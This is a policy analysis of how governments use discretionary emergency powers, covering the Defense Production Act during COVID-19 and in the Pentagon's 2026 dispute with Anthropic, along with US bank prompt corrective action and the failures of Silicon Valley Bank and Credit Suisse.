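Under Title I, an agency can attach a priority rating to a contract, and a company that cannot meet all its delivery dates must then fill the rated order first. The company can pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The president can also require a company to accept a contract it would rather refuse, and can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and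 Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites the former military appeals judge James Baker, who found that presidents have barely used that power since.

Title III concerns money. The government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and advance commitments to buy, so that companies build capacity they would otherwise think too risky. Title VII lets the government collect information from companies. It also allows agreements in which competitors coordinate with some protection from antitrust law, as GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) explains. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

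The Act sets conditions for using these powers, but it has no trigger specifying when the president should use them. He may use Title I whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. For a purchase commitment under Title III, he must generally find that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply what is needed in time. An official makes each of these findings by signing a document, and none of them is tied to a specific indicator or threshold.

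Because the Act is vague, presidents have been able to apply it to N95 respirators and language models, which nobody could have listed in 1950. The vagueness also means that a president who waits breaks no rule and misses no deadline, so critics can only say that they would have acted sooner.

### Routine use by the military

The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. A contracting officer adds the rating as an ordinary contract clause, and the president doesn't have to announce it. Civilian agencies use ratings far less often, but the Department of Homeland Security placed more than 1,000 rated orders in 2018, many for disaster relief. The Biden administration later used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula.

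The difference seems to be that orders for military goods are rated by default, whereas in 2020 someone had to decide to rate an order for medical supplies. The health department had delegated authority over health resources before the pandemic, so it could probably have rated an order for masks without waiting for the president.

GAO had seen this weakness in 2008, when it found that some agencies had no system or regulations for using priority ratings and recommended that they develop them. It also recommended that five civilian departments, including health, consider placing ratings before an emergency on contracts for items they were likely to need. The agencies developed their systems and later told GAO that procedures for advance ratings were either in place or under assessment. If a respirator contract had been signed and rated before the emergency, with only the quantity and date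 left to fill in, officials would have avoided several of the decisions they had to make in March 2020.

### March 2020

On 18 March, five days after declaring a nationwide emergency, President Trump gave Health Secretary Alex Azar the power to prioritize and allocate all health and medical resources. The order included the formal finding that the law requires for scarce materials, and it named ventilators and protective equipment. The government could then use these powers without any further legal step. That evening the president wrote on Twitter that he had signed the order only for a worst case.

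The next day the president said that governors should be buying their own supplies and that the federal government was not a shipping clerk. On 20 March General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, announced they would work together to increase Ventec's output. On 22 March the president gave his best-known reason for holding back from using the Act, saying that the United States did not nationalise its businesses and pointing to Venezuela as a country that had.

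On 23 March the president signed a second order under the Act, against hoarding and price gouging. On the morning of 24 March the head of FEMA, Peter Gaynor, said on television that the government would use the Act that day to obtain about 60,000 test kits. By the evening FEMA had found the kits without using the Act. The president wrote that day that he had not needed the Act because no company had refused to help. On 26 March he said he doubted that New York needed the 30,000 ventilators its governor was asking for.

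On Friday 27 March General Motors and Ventec announced that they would build ventilators at a General Motors plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Hours later the president directed Azar to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritise ventilator contracts, and complained that the company was wasting time. The government and the company had been arguing over price and numbers. On 8 April the health department signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, to be delivered by the end of August. Work had begun a week before the president's order, though the order may have hurried the negotiation.

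The president's objection about nationalisation was the weaker one, because under a rated order the owners keep the company and the government pays for what it buys. His argument that no company had refused was more plausible, but a rating also helps willing companies get supplies. Without one, they could rely only on goodwill and money. One manufacturer told GAO that demand for meltblown fabric, the filter material in N95 respirators, rose sharply that spring. It got its fabric in time because it could place rated orders with its own supplier.

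Threatening to use the Act and then holding back can also make sense. Baker observes that having the authority is sometimes enough to get a result by consultation. But the threat has to be believable, and a president weakens it by saying in public that compulsion is un-American. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, had urged the White House not to use the Act, so compelling a company was also an obvious political risk for a Republican president.

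### What the orders produced

GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) identified 43 contracts and agreements up to September 2020, initially worth about $3.9 billion, in which agencies had placed priority ratings or paid for new production. Officials told GAO that companies had delivered nearly all of the about 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts, along with 166.5 million respirators.

By September 2021 GAO's count had grown to more than 100 uses of "DPA and other actions". The total consists of 73 priority ratings, 60 projects to expand production and one agreement with industry, but 54 of the projects, worth about $2.9 billion, used other legal authority. Without those 54, the count is 80. The six projects under the Act were worth about $200 million. Agencies could evidently pay for a great deal of new capacity without invoking the Act, which makes its absence in February 2020 look somewhat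 less important than critics assumed.

Once agencies had started using ratings, they used them steadily. They placed 25 between March and June 2020, 22 of them for medical supplies such as respirators and ventilators. They placed another 33 by the end of the year, mostly for vaccines, treatments and tests.

GAO also found that few people knew how to use the law. The health department's contracting staff had little experience or training with the Act, and the department relied on the Pentagon to carry out its production projects. The department opened its own office for the Act in June 2020. FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees and borrowed 26 more during the pandemic, many of whom needed training. FEMA completed its agreement with industry on 17 August, five months after the nationwide emergency declaration. Officials said they could set up the next one faster because they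 now knew how.

This inexperience is easy to mistake for reluctance. A department whose staff have never rated a contract will be slow to do so even if its secretary is determined, and its lawyers will probably advise caution about an unfamiliar power. The Pentagon routinely rates its orders, so its staff know how to do it and do it by default.

### Whether earlier use would have helped

In March 2020, some members of Congress urged the administration to invoke the Act more quickly. Whether that would have saved many lives depends on which part of the Act they meant.

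A priority rating has to be attached to an order, and someone has to pay for that order. Congress did not pass the first emergency funding for COVID-19 until early March. If the president had delegated his Title I powers in January without requesting money, the health department could have required suppliers to fill its orders first, but it would have had little money to place any.

A rating also cannot create material that does not exist. American factories made about 46 million N95 respirators a month in March 2020. The health department and FEMA eventually placed ratings on orders for more than 800 million, over 17 months of output at that rate. Ratings also help less when many buyers have them. At one point, more than ten companies with rated contracts for ventilators and respirators were seeking meltblown fabric, and officials had to help them find other suppliers and methods. Giving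 one product priority can also delay another. A vaccine manufacturer warned GAO that ratings could limit supplies for other medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine, and agencies had to discuss whether rated oxygen for hospitals would leave water-treatment plants short.

Delay mattered most for Title III, because new capacity takes months to build. By May 2021, domestic production of N95 respirators had risen by 235 million a month, to 281 million. Four federally supported projects accounted for a little over 50 million of that increase, and manufacturers' own investments presumably accounted for most of the rest. Five of the six funded companies that GAO interviewed said the money let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. These companies had all received awards, and GAO warns that the sample is too small to represent the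 whole industry. Even so, the case for funding respirator production in January or February 2020 is strong, because the stockpile held so little.

Ventilators are a weaker case. The General Motors contract called for about 6,100 machines by 1 June, 54 days after signature. With the same lag, a contract signed on 31 January would have produced them by 25 March, before the worst weeks in New York. But General Motors had a factory and workers to spare in late March because the epidemic had halted car production, and in January it was still making cars. The nationwide shortage that governors feared also did not occur, partly because doctors learned to manage more patients without ventilators. Ordering the machines was still sensible given what officials knew in March, since having spare ventilators was far better than having patients go without.

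### Reports on AI training runs

The federal government first used the Act on AI companies to obtain information. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used Title VII to require companies to report on the training of their most powerful models, the protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and the results of safety tests in which people try to make the models misbehave.

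The order added a numerical threshold, which the Act itself lacks. Companies had to report when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any model then known had used. This was easy to measure, and a company could predict when it would reach the threshold. However, the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the order did not say what the government would do if a report contained something alarming.

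The AI reporting requirement did not last long enough to show how well it worked. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them. Republicans had called the requirement overreach, and President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as any new president can do with a predecessor's order issued under a standing power.

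### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He now threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by 27 February.

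Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and argued that the legality of an order would depend on what it demanded. The law clearly allows the Pentagon to require a company to fill its orders before those of other customers. But the Pentagon wanted something other than priority, and the statute is unclear on whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it does not already make.

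The mildest version of the demand was for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, since the model's weights and abilities would not change, and that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its usage rules are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody Claude without them. Under the regulations, a company may reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied the Act and AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power gave the government the stronger case.

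A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies claiming sweeping powers from ambiguous wording, and had recently struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs on similar grounds. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. The FBI relied on a weaker statute, so the comparison is limited. Retraining would also have raised the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are protected speech.

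FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act broadly, as allowing the government to force a company to accept contracts for products it does not normally make. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. Baker's reading seems better because the law threatens criminal penalties, though no court has had to decide the question.

The deadline passed without an order under the Act. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages defence contractors from dealing with it. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Rozenshtein had already noted the contradiction in calling a company a supply-chain risk while also calling its product so essential that the government must compel its sale. The Pentagon chose the risk label and gave up, at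 least on paper, the access it had been demanding.

Legal doubt may explain part of this choice. Anthropic would probably have challenged a Title I order in court within days, and a ruling against the government would have narrowed a power that the Pentagon uses hundreds of thousands of times a year. Until a court rules on such an order, officials can keep threatening to issue one.

### The export-control order of June 2026

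The government was much quicker to stop an AI company from supplying its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

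Export controls are also a standing power with wide discretion, and the same administration used them against the same company. Vague wording or a general dislike of interfering with business therefore can't explain why it acted in June but only threatened to in February. The most likely explanation is that a ban is easier to carry out. It needs no contract, money or cooperation, and the company only has to stop. An order to supply a service on new terms requires the company's engineers to do something, and can lead to a dispute over exactly what. The federal response to COVID-19 followed the same pattern, with travel restrictions in January and action on protective equipment in late March.

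Ease of use is not a reason to prefer a ban. If officials can impose one in a day, with no published threshold, they can also do so on weak evidence, and a company has little chance to object before it loses its customers.

### Expiry dates and extensions

Most of the Defense Production Act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress usually renews it for several years at a time, but since 2025 has done so for only months at a time.

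| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Continuing appropriations act for 2026 | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing appropriations act for 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Most of the Act was not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the gap between the first two rows of the table. It lapsed because its renewal was held up with the rest of the federal budget during a government shutdown, not because Congress objected to it. Congress then renewed it in one clause of the law that ended the shutdown. The latest extension is also a single sentence in a spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) between clauses on food aid and chemical-safety fees. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY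 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, reports that the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Unless Congress acts again, most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026.

An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole of the Gulf War. Other laws let the armed forces put their own orders first, so the war effort did not depend on the Act. A health department facing an epidemic would have fewer such laws to rely on. Short extensions also make Title III less useful, because a company deciding whether to build a factory wants to know that the programme will exist next year. The Congressional Research Service notes that short extensions have the benefit of giving Congress time to consider changes.

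### Reluctance or selective use

Presidents have used the Act for several purposes since 2020, which suggests that officials are not reluctant to use it in general. The Biden administration used Title III for clean energy as well as munitions. The second Trump administration has used the Act for minerals, coal, gas and electricity grids. On 22 October 2026 the president determined that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defence, which allowed federal funding for oil projects, pipelines and fuel storage, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026).

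The petroleum decision was itself late if it was meant to relieve a shortage. Crude oil and diesel prices had been surging for nearly eight months, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. The decision came 12 days before the midterm elections. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration planned to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output, and that experts were sceptical this would lower prices.

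The money comes from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025 with no written instructions beyond the Act itself. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) links several October announcements to places with competitive races. A $42 million grant went to a gas pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a toss-up district in New York. The vice-president announced support for a Texas refinery while campaigning for the Republican candidate in a toss-up Senate race, before the administration had settled the amount. A congressman with a potentially vulnerable seat featured in the announcement of up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia.

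The timing and location of the awards suggest electoral motives but do not prove them. Politicians of both parties like to announce federal money before an election, and the projects may have had merit. The largest award Roll Call lists, up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power stations, came months earlier and covered several states. Another $75 million was for a coal terminal in Oakland, California, where Republicans have no seat to defend. A preference for fossil fuels explains these choices at least as well as the election does.

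Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used an increasingly broad idea of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. The Act's wording does little to prevent this. Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the current administration has spent the Act's fund on coal, oil and gas even though the statute also favours renewable energy.

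The government used the Act selectively even in its response to COVID-19. In 2020, Congress gave the Defense Department $1 billion for pandemic purchases under the Act. GAO found that the department spent about $200 million of it on medical supplies, $100 million on a loan programme, and the rest on relieving financial distress among defence suppliers. The department knew these companies and had long experience of paying them.

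The government has thus mostly been eager to use the Act when giving money to companies that want it, and most hesitant when compelling companies that might object. Subsidies please their recipients and spread the cost over all taxpayers, while compulsion angers a company, may lead to a lawsuit and has no visible benefit if the shortage never comes. This fits the earlier account of blame avoidance, but political sympathy matters too. In 2020 the president was unwilling to be seen coercing business in general, but in 2026 his administration threatened a company with which it was in open dispute. The Act allowed both because it leaves the president entirely free to decide when and against whom to use it.

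The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would narrow that choice by allowing Title I priority orders only in response to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government has declared. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. It would also move many funding decisions from the president to other officials and allow some of the larger Title III awards without an act of Congress, which could speed up funding.

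The new condition might restrain a president who wanted to use Title I in a contract dispute, but only slightly, because the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens are already in force. It would not prevent delay. Azar declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, which would have met the bill's condition 47 days before the president signed his first order under the Act. The bill would not have required anyone to act during that time or to explain why they hadn't.

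## Failing banks: rules meant to prevent delay

American banking law, unlike the Defense Production Act, requires officials to take specified actions by set deadlines once a bank's finances fall to stated levels. Congress adopted these rules in 1991, after supervisors had let failing lenders stay open for much of the previous decade.

### Forbearance in the savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and made long-term home loans, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Many became insolvent, meaning they owed more than they owned. Supervisors could have closed them, but often practised *supervisory forbearance*, letting lenders that fell short of requirements carry on in the hope that they would recover. They also lowered the requirements and loosened the accounting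 rules, which made weak thrifts look healthier.

Regulators delayed closing insolvent thrifts partly because they lacked the money to repay insured depositors. In 1983 the thrifts' insurance fund had about $6 billion, while closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost an estimated $25 billion. It was also reasonable to hope that some thrifts would recover, and some did when interest rates fell.

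The owners of an insolvent lender have a strong incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift has assets worth $98 million and owes depositors $100 million, so closing it today would cost the insurance fund $2 million. If it stays open, its owners can make a risky investment with a one-in-four chance of gaining $12 million and a three-in-four chance of losing $8 million. On average the investment loses $3 million, but the owners have no equity left to lose. If the investment succeeds, they own a thrift worth $10 million, and if it fails, the insurance fund pays $10 million. The fund's expected loss rises from $2 million to $7.5 million.

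More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995. The economists Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut put the cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. Prompt closure would have avoided only part of this cost, because many thrifts were already insolvent when the decade began.

Supervisors of ordinary banks were also lenient. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision did not raise the bank's capital or correct the underlying problems. The three federal bank regulators could choose among many enforcement actions, but all preferred to work informally with banks.

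### Why banks don't believe a promise to be strict

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a well-meaning government may fail to keep a strict policy. In one of their examples, nobody should build houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not build levees there. People know that once the houses exist, it will make sense to protect them, so they build anyway, and the government builds the levees. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best policy when the time comes to carry it out.

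The same argument applies to banks. Suppose that closing a troubled bank does the public 10 units of harm, through disruption and lost credit, while keeping it open does 6 on average.

1. The supervisor promises to close any bank that gets into trouble.
2. Bankers ask what the supervisor will do on the day. Leniency will then cost 6 and closure 10, so a supervisor who cares about the public will be lenient.
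3. Bankers therefore ignore the promise and take more risks, which raises a bank's chance of getting into trouble from 2% to 20% a year.
4. The expected cost is now 1.2 a year for each bank (20% of 6). If bankers had believed the promise, it would have been 0.2 (2% of 10).

In this example, leniency is the cheaper choice each time a bank gets into trouble, but a reputation for leniency makes the public six times worse off. The supervisor is not avoiding blame or protecting a career, so better incentives for officials would not solve the problem. A law that removes the choice might solve it, if bankers expect officials to obey the law. But such a law would also rule out leniency when it would do no harm.

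### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 law created *prompt corrective action*, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital. Capital, the value of a bank's assets minus what it owes, absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. The table gives the thresholds in force in June 2026, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital category definitions*.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
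|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% |

The first three ratios divide progressively stricter measures of capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by total assets. To be in either of the top two categories, a bank must meet all of that category's thresholds. The fifth category, critically undercapitalised, covers any bank whose tangible equity (roughly, capital minus intangible assets such as goodwill) is 2% of total assets or less.

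The U.S. Code bars banks from paying dividends that would leave them undercapitalised. It generally gives an undercapitalised bank 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital and the bank's regulator 60 days to respond. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it needs approval to open branches or enter new lines of business.

When a bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, its regulator must take at least one action from a list that includes making the bank sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss its managers. Some actions, including a forced share sale or merger and a limit on the interest the bank pays depositors, are required unless the regulator determines that they would not help.

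Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalised, the regulator must put it into the hands of a receiver, who winds it up, or a conservator, who runs it. It may do something else only if it documents why that would be better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits, agrees. This exception lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. A receiver must take over if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so. Even then, the bank can avoid receivership if it meets several conditions, including positive net worth and sustainable earnings, and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

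Officials can still delay at the last stage, so it is not quite an automatic trigger. To delay, they have to give written reasons and persuade a second agency that would bear the loss. Under ordinary discretion, the official who wants to act has to persuade others.

### One bank's decline

A hypothetical bank has assets of $1,000 million and debts of $940 million. For simplicity, all its capital is tangible equity, and the leverage ratio is the first threshold it misses.

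| Date | Loss that quarter | Assets | Capital | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | – | $1,000m | $60m | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| 30 June | $15m | $985m | $45m | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 30 September | $10m | $975m | $35m | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 31 December | $10m | $965m | $25m | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 31 March | $8m | $957m | $17m | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised |

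The bank must submit its plan by mid-November, and the regulator has until mid-January to answer. By then the bank is significantly undercapitalised. A receiver must take over by 29 June unless the two agencies agree on another course of action.

If the accounts are accurate, closing the bank on 31 March costs the insurance fund nothing, because the receiver can sell the assets for $957 million and repay the full $940 million. But if buyers think the loans are worse than the accounts show and pay only 70% of the stated value, the receiver gets $670 million, leaving a shortfall of $270 million, or 28% of the assets' stated value.

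### What happened to failing banks after 2007

Losses of that size were typical in the financial crisis that began in 2007, the first serious test of the rules. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By then, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

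All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without going through prompt corrective action, and their median loss was 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The fund held $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 and was almost $21 billion in deficit by the end of 2009.

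This comparison leaves out any failures that the rules prevented. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that avoids trouble this way is not counted. Officials also said that the 90-day limit helped state regulators resist pressure to keep banks open and gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids.

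The main weakness is that capital is a lagging indicator. After borrowers miss payments, the bank estimates how much it will lose, and its capital falls only when it records the loss. Managers of a weak bank therefore have a reason to make optimistic estimates. At the end of 2007, bad loans were 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at similar healthy banks, but only 16 banks in the country were undercapitalised. Nearly half of the banks that went through the process and failed had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

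Supervisors had usually noticed the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a watch list, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But in half of the 60 failures GAO examined from January 2008 to June 2009, supervisors took no enforcement action until the last 180 days before the bank failed. That share fell to about 22% among later failures, so supervisors did become quicker during the crisis.

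An earlier trigger would cause more false alarms. GAO built a statistical model that used bad loans, earnings and access to cash as well as capital. In early 2008, the model put the average chance of failure within a year at 20% for banks that later failed without going through the process, and 3% for healthy banks. If those estimates are right, four in five banks with a 20% score would survive the year. By the cost-loss rule, intervening in such a bank makes sense if it costs less than a fifth of the loss it averts. The 270 failures cost the fund an average of $246 million each. If early action could have halved that loss, saving $123 million, it would have been worth spending up to about $25 million on each bank with a 20% score. Stopping dividends and inspecting the loan book would almost certainly cost less than that, but closing the bank could cost far more.

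GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and the regulators generally agreed. A council of regulators outlined possible changes in December 2011, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). Regulators have since raised the tier 1 thresholds and added the common equity measure, but every numerical threshold in the 2026 rules is still a capital ratio.

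An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assessment pricing methods* shows that banks in the largest groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 6% to count as well capitalised. (This ratio also counts commitments off the balance sheet.) In the latest amendment, of 1 December 2025, regulators replaced this requirement with a capital buffer, but large banks must still meet a 3% minimum to count as adequately capitalised.

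### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 while still well capitalised under these rules. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw deposits, most of which were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits.

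The capital ratios did not reflect the problem because the rules let the bank leave out most losses on bonds it had not sold. Under the rules in force before 2019, its regulatory capital at the end of 2022 would have been $1.9 billion lower, hardly enough to meet a trigger. Even the old rules would have excluded losses of about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity, on bonds it intended to keep until they matured.

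The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor and reviewed its own conduct in 2023. Its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times the number at similar firms. In November 2021 they had identified basic weaknesses in how the bank managed its access to cash. Staff questioned whether they could reasonably lower a rating they had confirmed as satisfactory only that July, and they left it unchanged. The first downgrade of any kind came in August 2022. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

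According to the review, supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus while the bank deteriorated. Regional supervisors had the authority to change ratings but usually sought the agreement of staff in Washington. Staff also reported pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they dropped an enforcement agreement about the bank's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The review attributes the delays partly to a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's relaxation of its own rules, which postponed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

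A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) put more weight on the failure to enforce existing standards, and argued that many of the supervisors' findings were not about the financial risks that caused the bank to fail. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also concluded that examiners should have looked more closely at rising interest rates.

The best evidence for the witness's view is that the bank had already broken a liquidity requirement. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's review found that the shortfall violated a regulation and should have led supervisors to demand immediate action. Supervisors therefore had a non-capital trigger eight months before the bank failed, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as an "operational" problem. A new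 liquidity trigger would need to leave less room for such interpretation.

Supervisors can also move a well-capitalised bank down a capital category if its management is rated less than satisfactory and the problems remain uncorrected. The August downgrade appears to have met that condition, but supervisors did not use the power. Doing so would have had limited direct effects, and news of it might have started the run sooner. But an earlier run would have hit the bank when its losses were smaller and it had more time to find cash.

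Deposit insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per customer, but after the failure the government protected all deposits by invoking an exception for risks to the whole financial system. This probably prevented runs on similar banks, but it also gave large depositors elsewhere a reason to expect the same treatment, as Kydland and Prescott's argument implies.

### Credit Suisse's unused resolution plan

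Nine days later, the Swiss authorities set aside a plan they had spent months preparing. After the 2008 crisis, governments had agreed on ways to put a large bank through *resolution*, an orderly process that keeps its essential services running and makes investors bear the losses. The main tool is *bail-in*, which cancels a bank's bonds or turns them into shares to give the bank new capital. In *Managing the Next Financial Crisis* (2018), the Group of Thirty, made up of senior bankers and former officials, warned that no crisis had yet tested these arrangements and that authorities would still need discretionary tools in extreme cases.

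Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system. In October 2022, after years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The bank survived because it had large reserves of cash and assets it could sell easily. From the summer of 2022, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, met intensively with foreign authorities to prepare for resolution. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), two valuations suggested that after a full bail-in the bank would reopen with common equity of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. The foreign authorities said they were ready to support the plan.

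A second run on Credit Suisse began on 15 March 2023. That evening FINMA and the Swiss central bank declared that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA judged that it no longer had enough cash to survive. The government arranged for a rival bank, UBS, to buy Credit Suisse with the support of public guarantees and central bank loans. FINMA said it would have carried out the resolution plan if the two banks had not reached an agreement that day.

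The authorities doubted that resolution would restore confidence. A bail-in would have given Credit Suisse a lot of capital, but officially it already had enough, and its customers were leaving because they no longer trusted it. Lawyers had also found unresolved problems with carrying out a bail-in across borders. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, worried about the economic fallout, and BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports that she did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank.

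Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A merger with a bank that customers trusted addressed the run more directly than new capital would have. But the public loans that supported the takeover could have supported a resolution too. Being the first to use an untested procedure is risky, but if every government refused for that reason, the procedure would never be tested.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of major economies, concluded that the episode showed its framework to be sound, because the Swiss had a workable alternative to the takeover. That is a generous reading from the body that wrote the framework. The plan may have been useful as a fallback that let the authorities negotiate without fearing a total collapse, but it is still unknown whether it would have stopped the run. The Board itself asked why the authorities had not chosen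 resolution, and called for better public sources of emergency cash and more rehearsals.

An investigative committee of the Swiss Parliament (2024) blamed Credit Suisse's directors and executives, who had defied many interventions by FINMA, and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. The Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024) credits the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, took the inquiry as confirmation that the takeover had been better than the alternatives.

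The committee was more critical of the years before. In 2017 FINMA granted Credit Suisse relief from its capital requirements. Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024) reports the committee's finding that the relief hid the bank's true condition and prevented timely corrective measures. Without it, the bank would have fallen below its minimum capital in 2022, according to *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio*. FINMA's leniency thus kept the bank from crossing a threshold that might have forced a decision months before the final run.

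The takeover cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, but investors who held the bonds intended for bail-in lost nothing. They now have less reason to believe that a government will impose losses on them next time. Switzerland also has fewer alternatives if UBS fails, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it. In June 2025 the Federal Council proposed making UBS hold enough capital to cover its foreign subsidiaries in full, and giving FINMA stronger powers to intervene early.

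## Capital buffers: rules with room for judgement

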